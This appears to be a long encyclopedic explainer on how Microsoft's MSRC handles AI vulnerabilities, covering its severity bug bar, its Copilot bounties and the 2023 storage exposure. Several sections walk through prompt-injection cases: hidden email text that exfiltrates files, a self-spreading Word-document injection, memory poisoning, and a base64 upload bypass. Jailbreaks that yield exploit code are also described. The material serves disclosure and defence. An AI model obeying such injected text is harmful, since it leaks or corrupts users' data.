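# The Microsoft Security Response Center blog on AI vulnerabilities and bounties

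## What the MSRC blog is and how Microsoft discloses flaws

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) is the team at Microsoft that receives reports of security flaws in the company's products, investigates them, and coordinates their repair and disclosure. Reports come from Microsoft's engineers and from outside researchers, to whom the company sometimes pays a reward called a bounty. Since 2023, MSRC has used its blog to announce bounties for flaws in AI products such as Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, to explain how the company defends those products, and to give its account of incidents. In 2026 it also began writing about the use of AI to find flaws.

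### From report to publication

MSRC handles AI flaws through the same process as flaws in Windows. Microsoft asks a researcher who finds a flaw, such as a way to make Copilot leak a user's mail, to follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it only once the vendor has had time to fix it. The researcher submits the report through an online portal. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, the report should name the type of flaw and the affected product, show the result of a successful attempt, and include a proof of concept, meaning the steps or code that trigger the flaw. Microsoft judges reports filed since October 20, 2026 by a newer set of requirements.

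Microsoft describes what happens after a report is submitted in a guide for researchers, *What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft*. A triage team checks, usually within two business days, that the report concerns a security vulnerability. If it does, the report gets a case number and a case manager, and MSRC tries to reproduce the problem, which takes from a few days to two weeks. The team also rates the flaw's severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low.

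MSRC sends flaws rated Critical or Important to the product's engineers for a fix. It closes the case if the flaw is rated Moderate or Low, or if the product is behaving as designed. The portal then shows the status "Complete", but Microsoft warns researchers that this does not mean anyone has fixed the flaw.

If the case goes forward, the bounty team decides on payment once the assessment is over, so the researcher may be paid before the flaw is fixed. Under Microsoft's published bounty rules, the first person to submit an eligible report receives the award, even if Microsoft already knew of the flaw but had not yet released a fix. Later reporters usually get nothing unless they add something new. The engineers' work tends to take longest. When it is done, MSRC sets a release date, checks how the researcher wants to be credited, publishes the fix and closes the case. Until the fix is published,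 the researcher may not show the work to third parties, including the reviewers of an academic paper. Once the case is closed, the researcher may discuss the flaw, though Microsoft recommends waiting another 30 days so that customers can update.

The definition in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets no deadline for the company. It makes an exception for attacks already under way, when the researcher and vendor are supposed to work together on an early public warning. Besides vulnerabilities, it covers "content-related issues", a phrase broad enough to include what an AI model writes. The guides for researchers make permission to publish depend on a fix, which leaves unclear when someone may speak about a flaw that Microsoft has decided not to fix.

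Some researchers publish flaws without telling Microsoft first. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), posted on May 27, the MSRC team named six flaws disclosed this way and called the release of attack code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". The team also mentioned legal cases against attackers and those who enable them. The blogger Jericho replied in *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please* (2026) that MSRC has a "myopic" view of disclosure and little sense of its own history. The practice continued. Krebs on Security's *A record breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reports that a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse, who claims to have worked at Microsoft, published a new exploit immediately after the June fixes came out and promised more Windows exploits for July's release day.

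### Where Microsoft publishes

News of a flaw can appear on several Microsoft sites. The MSRC blog carries articles, while the Security Update Guide is a database with one entry per flaw, listed by CVE number, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-24301. Many entries appear on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month, when MSRC releases fixes for most products. Microsoft gives more than 100 makers of security software the details in advance so that they can prepare their own protections, according to its *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025). The monthly batches have become very large. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted about 1,090 new Microsoft CVEs that month and about 1,400 the month before.

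Microsoft's acknowledgement pages list the people who reported flaws, and AI safety now has its own page. In November 2025 that *Acknowledgements* page listed only David Noever of the company PeopleTec, dated January 31 of that year. Microsoft credits most bounty winners on its general acknowledgement pages, so the AI safety page is not a count of AI flaws.

Readers often mistake posts on the Microsoft Security Blog, a separate publication, for MSRC's, understandably, since it published the 2025 article about MSRC's work and its advance warnings to security companies. The blog also published a warning from Microsoft about "Summarize with AI" buttons that can skew an assistant's later advice, with a hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a manipulated assistant's recommendation. Describing a threat in such a post does not commit MSRC to treating it as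 a vulnerability.

AI is one subject among many on the MSRC blog itself. In October 2023 Microsoft ran the announcement of its AI bounty between a notice about a denial-of-service attack and congratulations to the quarter's top researchers. The blog's AI posts fall into five kinds:

- Rules for judging and publishing flaws. On June 27, 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a new policy on CVEs for cloud services, which applies to Copilot because Copilot is one. The AI bug bar, the company's severity table for AI flaws, belongs with these rules; Search Engine Journal noted a recent update to the AI severity ratings when the first AI bounty opened.
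- Bounties. That first program, for the AI features of the Bing search engine, dates from October 12, 2023, when Microsoft (2023) announced it at BlueHat, its security conference.
- Defenses. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*.
- Incidents. On September 18, 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported that one of its researchers had exposed internal data while sharing AI models.
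- AI-led discovery. In May 2026, in Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), the company attributed many of that month's finds to its own AI tools. It added that it was not changing its bug bar.

### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

Indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that researchers report to Microsoft. In this attack, a language model treats text from an outside source, such as an email or a web page, as instructions.

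Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarize an email from a supplier. Hidden in the email, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to look up a confidential document and pass on its contents. To produce the summary, the software combines the email and the worker's request into one piece of text and gives it to the model. The model has learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and nothing in that text reliably separates the worker's instructions from the sender's. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the attacker can use the assistant's existing access to the worker's files without needing the worker's computer or password.

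In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and coaxes a chatbot into producing material that its rules forbid. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* gives the example of a person who gets a customer service tool to generate offensive content. Microsoft also calls this direct prompt injection. Its product teams made the same distinction between direct and indirect attacks in March 2024, when *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced filters for both.

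Direct and indirect attacks differ in who wrote the hostile instructions. If a user pastes a web page into a chat window without knowing that it contains a hidden command, the attack is still indirect and the user is the victim, even though the user entered all the text the model received.

Microsoft counts a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact. The injection might leak the victim's private data to the attacker, which is called data exfiltration, or cause an action the user never intended, such as sending colleagues a fraudulent link from the user's account. An email that only makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme would not count, because it changes the output without hurting anyone.

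### The 2023 storage exposure

The September 2023 incident arose from how Microsoft researchers shared AI models, not from a failure in the models. They had published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a link for downloading the files. The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a signed web address that grants access to storage in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what visitors can do with them, and when it expires. This one covered the entire storage account, gave visitors full control, and was valid until 2051.

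The cloud security company Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups held passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The link also let visitors change files, and the models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them and infected the computers of people who downloaded them.

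The token first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, its owners extended it by thirty years. Wiz reported the problem to MSRC on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft finished its internal investigation on August 16, and both companies published accounts of the incident on September 18.

Microsoft's post and Wiz's give the same cause and the same dates for the report and the repair. Microsoft also disclosed that its own scanning system had detected the link but that the alert was wrongly labeled a "false positive", a damaging detail that outsiders could not have known. Microsoft said it had corrected the underlying fault and widened its scans to catch any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

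The accounts differ on how serious the exposure was. Microsoft stressed that it involved no customer data and that customers did not need to take any action. It described the contents as two former employees' backups and their messages with colleagues, gave no figure for the volume, and did not mention that visitors could overwrite the models. Wiz put the volume in its headline. TechTarget quoted Shir Tamari of Wiz as saying that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link. Wiz's findings do not contradict Microsoft's assurance about customer data, but someone who read only the MSRC post would not learn that people downloading the models had been at risk.

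Microsoft and Wiz also disagree about blame. Microsoft said the fault lay in how its researcher handled one token, and that the SAS feature had no vulnerability. Wiz blamed the feature as well. Azure keeps no record when a user creates a token of this type, sets no limit on how long it can last, and offers no way to cancel it except by replacing the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Wiz advised against using such tokens for outside sharing. Both positions are tenable, since the token worked as configured but the feature's design made the mistake hard to notice.

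Future incidents of this kind may have only one detailed account. Trend Micro, another security company, investigated overly permissive Microsoft tokens. In *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, it passed on the message to other researchers that using a token to open other people's data breaks Microsoft's bounty rules, and that they may report a suspicious token without trying it. This protects the data, but it also means that outsiders who follow the rules could not produce an inventory like Wiz's.

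The OECD has since listed the exposure as an AI incident, in *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023). The stated reason is that AI researchers caused the leak while sharing models. Counts of AI incidents based on such lists therefore include some ordinary access errors.

### CVEs for cloud services

A flaw in Windows almost has to become public, because customers must install the fix. Copilot runs largely on Microsoft's servers, where the company can fix a flaw without customers noticing. Under its earlier policy, Microsoft would not normally have issued a CVE for such a fix. A 2019 change to the CVE program's rules allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws that customers or other parties had to act on. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), the company issued them when it had a specific message to send.

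Researchers complained that this left out too much. In 2022 the security company Tenable found that Microsoft had patched a cloud flaw Tenable had reported, but had not told the company. TechTarget reported that Tenable's researcher accused MSRC of habitually playing down the severity of such problems.

Microsoft changed the policy in its June 27 post, *Toward greater transparency* (2024). MSRC promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. The CVE program had recently revised its rules again. Organizations that issue CVE numbers, including Microsoft, should now publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm *or* if it requires action or a risk assessment by others. Microsoft emphasized the "or", which means that the potential for significant harm is enough by itself. For customers who want to see only the flaws they must deal with, Microsoft added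 a column to the Security Update Guide showing whether they need to act. In the public CVE record, the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" marks flaws that require no customer action.

Microsoft now discloses Copilot flaws this way. In June 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) listed CVE-2026-42824, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its release notes. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*, customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its side.

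The 2024 promise covers only critical flaws, though Microsoft may choose to publish lesser ones. MSRC assigns the severity ratings, so its rating of a Copilot flaw also determines whether Microsoft has committed to disclosing it. If a flaw is rated below critical, the public may have to learn about it from the researcher who found it, once the confidentiality rules allow publication.

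## When Microsoft counts an AI flaw as a vulnerability

MSRC judges reports of AI flaws against a published severity table called the AI bug bar. A hidden instruction can receive the highest rating if it makes Copilot send a victim's files to an attacker, but it receives no severity rating if it only makes Copilot write a misleading summary.

### How the AI bug bar developed

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (November 2019) wrote guidance to help Microsoft's engineers triage attacks on machine-learning systems. It described nine threats, including poisoning the data a model learns from and shining colored light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't stop. The guidance covered only deliberate attacks. It assigned no severity levels, but now refers readers to MSRC's table for them.

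MSRC announced the table in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which an author with the username anpaverd posted on August 8, 2023. It had three categories:

- Inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes a model's responses to particular requests but leaves the model itself alone.
- Model manipulation, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the finished model misbehaves, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen input sets off.
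- Inferential information disclosure, in which an attacker questions a model to work out something private, such as a record in its training data.

Older categories still apply to AI products. If someone takes a model's files from badly configured storage, MSRC treats the case as ordinary information disclosure, so an error like the 2023 storage exposure can be classified without the AI table.

In its 2023 post, MSRC judged "command injection" by how far the injected instruction changed the model's behavior. Making the model "perform a completely different task" counted as a vulnerability, but adding irrelevant information to the input did not. MSRC excluded cases in which only the attacker saw the result, and assigned a higher severity when other users saw it.

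In a later, undated version of the table, Microsoft changed the name to prompt injection and based the rating on what the attacker could steal or do. If the attacker can only influence the output, the severity column lists "Content-related issue" instead of a rating. This version has no higher rating for output that other users see. A manipulated answer shown to a victim was therefore more likely to count as a vulnerability in 2023 than it is now.

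Microsoft also narrowed its rules on extracting system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. In 2023 the severity of an extraction depended on how sensitive the prompt was, but the later table puts every extraction out of scope. The bounty rules also narrowed. In late 2024 Microsoft excluded supposed leaks in which the model had made up the system prompt, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* now excludes any attack that aims to leak one.

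Microsoft had removed model manipulation from the bug bar by September 16, 2025, when it also removed it from the Copilot bounty's award table, giving alignment with the bug bar as the only reason. Microsoft had previously rated poisoning a model that served other users as Critical. It may still accept such a report, because it reserves the right to classify flaws that the table does not cover, but researchers can no longer tell in advance how it would rate one. Content-related issues gained their own part of the bug bar, where Microsoft marks kinds of harmful content as in or out of scope without assigning a severity. Researchers report these issues through the same portal as vulnerabilities, under the label "AI derived harm", and cannot earn a Copilot bounty for them.

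### How the ratings work

Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any action by the victim (a zero-click attack). If the victim has to do something, such as click a link, the rating drops to Important. The same two ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker makes small changes to a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong. In its 2023 post, Microsoft required a clear change to a valid input that consistently produced errors and had a demonstrable security impact, so finding a question that a model answers badly is not enough.

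MSRC treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Its rating for CVE-2026-42824, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw known as SearchLeak, departed from the table. The attack needed one click, which would suggest a rating of Important, but according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft gave the flaw a maximum severity of Critical.

For attacks that infer private information, the severity depends on the sensitivity of what the attacker learns. Microsoft sorts data into four classes. Customer and payment data are Highly Confidential, secret source code is Confidential, postal codes that do not identify anyone are General, and open-source code is Public. In the version of the bug bar that still included model manipulation, the ratings were:

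| Attack | What the attacker obtains | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole training set, such as the share of sensitive records | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | A missing detail of a known training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
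| Training data reconstruction | A sufficiently accurate copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed or uploaded | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's design, or its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Critical | Important | Low |
| Prompt extraction | The system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

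Only model stealing can be rated Critical, so copying a confidential model rates higher than reconstructing customers' records from its training data. Yet in Microsoft's table for ordinary online services, a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data is Critical. The AI rating may be lower because an attacker who queries a model often gets only a good guess at the data. Microsoft accepts reports of such attacks only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy.

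Microsoft rates membership inference no higher than Moderate. If a researcher proved that a medical model was trained on a particular patient's record, Microsoft would recognize this as a vulnerability but, as with other Moderate flaws, would not commit to fixing it.

### Why prompt injection is not in itself a vulnerability

Microsoft gave its reasoning in the July 2025 article on defenses. The argument runs as follows:

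1. The reason for putting any text into a model's input is to influence its output.
2. In many cases this influence has no effect on the user's security.
3. A flaw is a vulnerability only if it has a security impact.
4. Prompt injection is therefore a technique, which becomes part of a vulnerability only when it leads to such an impact.

The opening premise is true, but it overlooks the difference between supplying information and giving instructions. A supplier's email should provide facts for a summary, but it should not tell the assistant which facts to leave out. Microsoft relies on this distinction when it defines prompt injection as text that a model mistakes for legitimate instructions. Microsoft can accept the objection that any such mistake is a failure, whatever its consequences, because many software failures are not security vulnerabilities.

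The argument depends on the third premise, and on what "security impact" includes. Security engineers traditionally protect the integrity of information as well as its secrecy. If an attacker breaks into a database and changes a sales figure, that falls under MSRC's ordinary category of tampering. If hidden text makes Copilot report the wrong figure, the reader may make the same bad decision, but under the bug bar this is a content-related issue. Microsoft could answer that the original file is intact and that models make mistakes without an attacker. But a deliberate error is more dangerous than a random one, because the attacker chooses what the reader will believe.

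The answer is even weaker when the assistant edits files. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Microsoft 365 Copilot quietly alter a report. Copilot also copies the instructions into the finished file, from which they can spread to the next document. Microsoft issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. The attack can do damage without any data leaving the company. It is hard to say whether it counts as manipulated output or as an action performed on the user's behalf, because Copilot's output here is the user's file.

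A rule that made every successful injection a vulnerability would work badly. Microsoft describes reliable detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem, so products that read outside text would have a vulnerability that nobody could close. MSRC would also have to process reports of harmless injections alongside reports of stolen mail. Under Microsoft's rule, engineers can focus on damage they can prevent even when an injection succeeds. The drawback is that a flaw's status depends on the product around the model. The same hidden sentence may be a content issue in an assistant that can only write summaries and a Critical vulnerability in one that can send mail, so a flaw's classification can change whenever Microsoft gives Copilot a new ability.

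### Four test cases

If a user persuades Copilot to print its developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, Microsoft does not count this as a vulnerability, however sensitive the instructions are. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, is more conditional. According to a summary by TecnetOne, an IT company, OWASP holds that exposure is not inherently a vulnerability but becomes a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer uses it to enforce security rules. Microsoft would therefore exclude the leak of a prompt containing a password, which OWASP would treat as a real risk. If the password then opened a database, a researcher could presumably report that access under Microsoft's ordinary rules.

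Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* recounts a Microsoft scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site. The end of the web address contains hidden instructions. When the analyst asks an AI assistant for a summary, the assistant reads those instructions and produces something misleading or incomplete. Nobody steals data or runs code. Under the bug bar this is a content-related issue, even though Microsoft considers the technique serious enough to warn customers about. Content-related issues have no severity, so this one also falls outside Microsoft's promise to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws.

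Some assistants store facts about a user for later conversations, and a prompt can plant a false memory among them. In its warning about "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies meant to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources or recommend them first. The bug bar fits this case poorly because Microsoft defines inference manipulation as changing responses to individual requests, whereas a false memory can affect many later requests without altering the model. Planting the memory is a content-related issue if it only influences output, but it could be Important or Critical if saving the memory is a privileged action on the user's behalf. The table does not settle which reading is right.

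The classification is easier if the memory helps an attacker steal data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports on a chain of flaws that let a web page put an attacker's instructions into the victim's permanent Copilot memory when Copilot summarized the page. Varonis, the security company that found the chain, warned that the instructions survived a password change. Other parts of the chain exposed the victim's emails, files and calendar, so the chain falls under the rule on data exfiltration.

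An email that makes the assistant send out files is a vulnerability on any reading of the table. Its severity rating depends on whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft gives clicks as its example of user interaction, but does not say whether asking the assistant for a summary counts. If it does count, few attacks through a summary could be rated Critical.

### The Copilot reports that Microsoft rejected

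In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell publicly described four problems in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. Two were ways to extract the system prompt, one by direct prompt injection and the other by indirect prompt injection. Another got around Copilot's limits on file types. Russell converted a forbidden file to base64, a standard way of writing any file as plain text. He then pasted the text into the chat and had Copilot rebuild the file. In the fourth, Russell ran commands inside the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses for its own work.

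According to TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the behavior crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave no access to unauthorized data or extra privileges. The security blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's decision that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

Some other researchers argued that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so Russell had run into a known limit of the technology. Russell objected that Anthropic's assistant Claude refused the same inputs, and concluded that the fault lay in how Microsoft checked user input. Another researcher supported Russell's concern with the example of a Word document whose hidden text made Copilot behave erratically and crash.

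Russell's comparison with Claude counters the claim that nothing can be done, since Microsoft could probably block an input that Claude blocks. But Microsoft based its decision on who could be harmed, not on that claim. The file bypass is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because Microsoft restricts uploads for a security reason and the restriction failed. Even so, a user who smuggles a file into their own session has attacked nobody else unless the file can escape the isolated environment, and Russell did not report an escape.

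Microsoft applied the same test that month and reached a different result. HackingPassion reports that about a week after Russell's disclosure, the company patched Reprompt, a Copilot flaw that let an attacker collect a victim's conversation history and other personal data after one click. Reprompt also used injected prompts, but it counted as a vulnerability because the information went to someone else.

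### How other AI vendors draw the line

Microsoft's rules are unusually detailed for the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They gathered 168 policy documents, compared the policies that mentioned AI with older versions, and sorted the companies by their stance:

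- 46 were proactive, meaning they addressed AI flaws and said something about how to report them.
- 115 were silent. They accepted security reports but did not discuss AI.
- 103 were restrictive, though only seven of these explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find.

The vendor of the coding tool Cursor had no policy on AI flaws but still fixed one that used prompt injection. Microsoft was one of nine "active supporters" among the proactive companies, and it had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor.

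Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten included it and four excluded it. Of those that mentioned jailbreaks, three included them and eight excluded them. Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks, that they affect only the user's own session, resembles Microsoft's answer to Russell. OpenAI's reason is that such problems are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly. If someone found a fix, OpenAI's reason would no longer apply, but Google's still would because it is based on who is harmed.

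Piao and colleagues also found that policies lagged behind research and real incidents. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for prompt injection. Policies also concentrated on technical flaws, while toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the reported incidents involving these vendors. That figure probably overstates their share of all incidents, because the incident database relies on news reports and public submissions, and a company may fix a technical flaw that no journalist hears about. It still suggests that the content issues Microsoft gives no severity rating are a large part of what the public experiences as AI failure.

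### A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak can harm people outside the conversation, because someone who gets a model to write an attack program may then use that program on others. A test confined to the user's session would miss this harm. In June 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, prepared with partners in a program called Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that the partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

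The draft followed a dispute over a jailbreak. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers allegedly got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Without an agreed scale, it was hard to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces the four criteria in the draft. The comparison is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. A jailbreak scores higher under the draft if:

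- it lets the user do more than widely available tools already allow, which the draft calls capability gain;
- the same technique works for many kinds of harmful task;
- it takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack;
- other people can easily learn the technique.

The score can fall over time without any change to the model. IT Brief New Zealand gives Anthropic's example of a jailbroken model that finds a software flaw. This would give an attacker a major gain before the flaw is public, but no gain once ordinary scanners and other models can find it.

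Microsoft's bug bar measures what an attacker can do to another user of a particular product, while Anthropic's draft measures what a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's abilities anywhere. The newsletter Resilient Cyber criticizes the draft for leaving out the product, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. It also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models are rated, and suggests that OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws would be a better place for it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

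The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that isn't independent, since Microsoft and Anthropic helped found it. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft.

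## What Microsoft pays for, and what changed when AI began finding flaws

Microsoft pays for a flaw in the consumer versions of Copilot only if the flaw is rated Moderate or higher, can still be exploited in the latest version, and affects the security of someone other than the attacker. The researcher must test from a personal account and identify in the report the chat in which the attack worked. A report that earns no money may still earn the researcher public credit if it leads to a fix.

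Besides system prompt leaks and content-related issues, Microsoft excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which researchers should report to OpenAI, and cases in which a model only appears to run code. It also excludes attacks that need extensive or unlikely action by the victim, and types of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft is working on general defenses against prompt injection, so it could cite that last exclusion against almost any injection. Its award table has a row for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, so it evidently reads the rule more narrowly, but researchers have no way of knowing how narrowly.

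### How the AI bounties grew

Microsoft opened its first AI bounty in October 2023. It covered Bing's chat and image tools on the web and in the Edge browser, the Start app and Skype. Awards ran from $2,000 to $15,000, and flaws rated Moderate earned nothing. Microsoft moved the program to Copilot in 2024 and raised the awards that November.

Microsoft's February 2025 post *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* extended the program to more consumer products, including Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, and offered up to $5,000 for flaws rated Moderate. Microsoft also began rating Copilot reports against its severity table for ordinary online services as well as the AI bug bar, so a missing access check on Copilot's website could now earn an award even if the language model was not involved.

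In December 2025 Microsoft put all its online services in scope for bounties by default, including any third-party code they contain. Researchers no longer had to find a bounty program that named the service.

Microsoft ran a separate program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, from February 17 to March 18, 2026, with advertised awards of $250 to $30,000. Only participants in a live hacking event were eligible. Other researchers could still receive an award under the company's standard policy, which can cover reports outside a particular program.

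The table lists the top awards for selected flaws after Microsoft's April 2026 revisions. Each amount is for a high-quality report.

| Type of flaw | Consumer Copilot: Critical | Important | Moderate | Microsoft 365 Copilot: Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
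| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

Suppose hidden text on a web page makes the assistant send a victim's conversation history to an attacker, without the victim clicking anything. In 2023, a researcher who reported this flaw in Bing Chat could expect between $2,000 and $15,000. Under the 2026 table, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for it as inference manipulation or up to $12,000 as information disclosure. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so the researcher should get $12,000 if Microsoft accepts both labels. A badly documented report would earn $4,000. If the victim had to click a link, the severity rating would normally drop to Important and the top award to $6,000.

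The advertised maximum bounty doubled between 2023 and 2026, but only ordinary software flaws can earn it. Microsoft offers at most $8,000 for manipulating the model itself, just over half the 2023 maximum. AI researchers have gained at the lower end, where Microsoft now pays up to $1,000 for proof that a record was in a model's training data. That flaw is rated Moderate at most and would have earned nothing in 2023. MSRC normally closes Moderate cases without a fix, so Microsoft may pay for a flaw and leave it in place.

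An information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot earned a third less than one in the consumer product, even though the business version can read a company's mail and files. The business program's advertised range began at $250, but the smallest award in its table was $1,250.

### Contests and annual totals

The live event was part of Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's hacking contest for cloud and AI products. The 2025 contest drew over 600 submissions and paid $1.6 million. The 2026 contest drew nearly 700 and paid $2.3 million. Both years' figures combine cloud and AI flaws. The submission counts include those that earned nothing, so dividing the money by the submissions does not give the average award.

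Across all its programs, Microsoft paid $17 million for 1,469 eligible reports in the year to June 2025, and over $20 million for 2,531 in the year to June 2026. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the later sum went to 562 researchers. The number of paid reports rose by 72% and the total paid by about 18%, so the average award fell from about $11,600 to about $7,900.

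The average could have fallen without any cut in Microsoft's rates if researchers sent in more small flaws, which the changes to the rules encouraged. Microsoft paid for Moderate Copilot flaws during only the last five months of the earlier year but throughout the later one. AI may have had the same effect by making minor flaws easier to find. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*, names AI tools as one cause of the surge in reports. Figures by severity and product would be needed to choose between these explanations.

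The annual and contest totals do not include a separate figure for AI products, so outsiders cannot work out how much Microsoft has paid for reports of Copilot flaws, or whether the higher awards brought in more of them.

### AI as the finder

In April 2026 MSRC turned to using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic had given Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected organizations. In *Strengthening secure software at global scale*, Tom Gallagher, who runs engineering at MSRC, wrote that recent models with good security tools could find flaws at a level "approaching experienced human security researchers". He expected Microsoft to find more flaws, and find them earlier, because AI systems can work around the clock. MSRC was automating more of its checks on incoming reports but keeping human developers involved in repairs.

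The post offered little evidence for the claim about finding flaws. The one test it described, CTI-REALM, measures how well AI agents do detection engineering, which means writing rules to detect attacks in progress. Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models, but Gallagher gave no scores.

In the note accompanying the May release, Microsoft said it expected releases to keep growing "for some time" and warned customers to prepare for more urgent fixes between the monthly dates. AI was finding new flaws, mostly of familiar types, in code that Microsoft's engineers had already studied closely. The bug bar had not changed, so a flaw needed the same severity to qualify for a fix whether a person or AI had found it.

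Much stronger evidence came from Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, on the Microsoft Security Blog. It introduced MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness, a system that runs more than 100 specialized AI agents on several different models. MDASH works through source code in five stages:

1. It indexes the code and uses past changes to map where an attacker might get in.
2. One group of agents scans likely places and records possible flaws, with evidence.
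3. A second group produces arguments for and against each finding, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.
4. The system merges duplicate findings.
5. Where the type of flaw allows it, the system builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw, which proves that it exists.

One flaw that MDASH helped find was in the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted network connections. The service copied a record but not the block of memory it pointed to, so two records shared one block. During cleanup the service released the block twice, which could let a remote attacker run code on the machine without a password. The code involved was spread over six files, so nobody could spot the mistake by reading just one. The best clue was another place in the same code where the programmers had handled the copy correctly.

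Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 flaws, four of them Critical. The company presented all 16 as part of the May release, although it had patched at least two of them in April, including the one just described.

Microsoft also reported that MDASH found all 21 flaws the company had planted in a driver it uses for job interviews, with no false alarms in that run. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. However, an interview exercise is presumably simpler than Windows.

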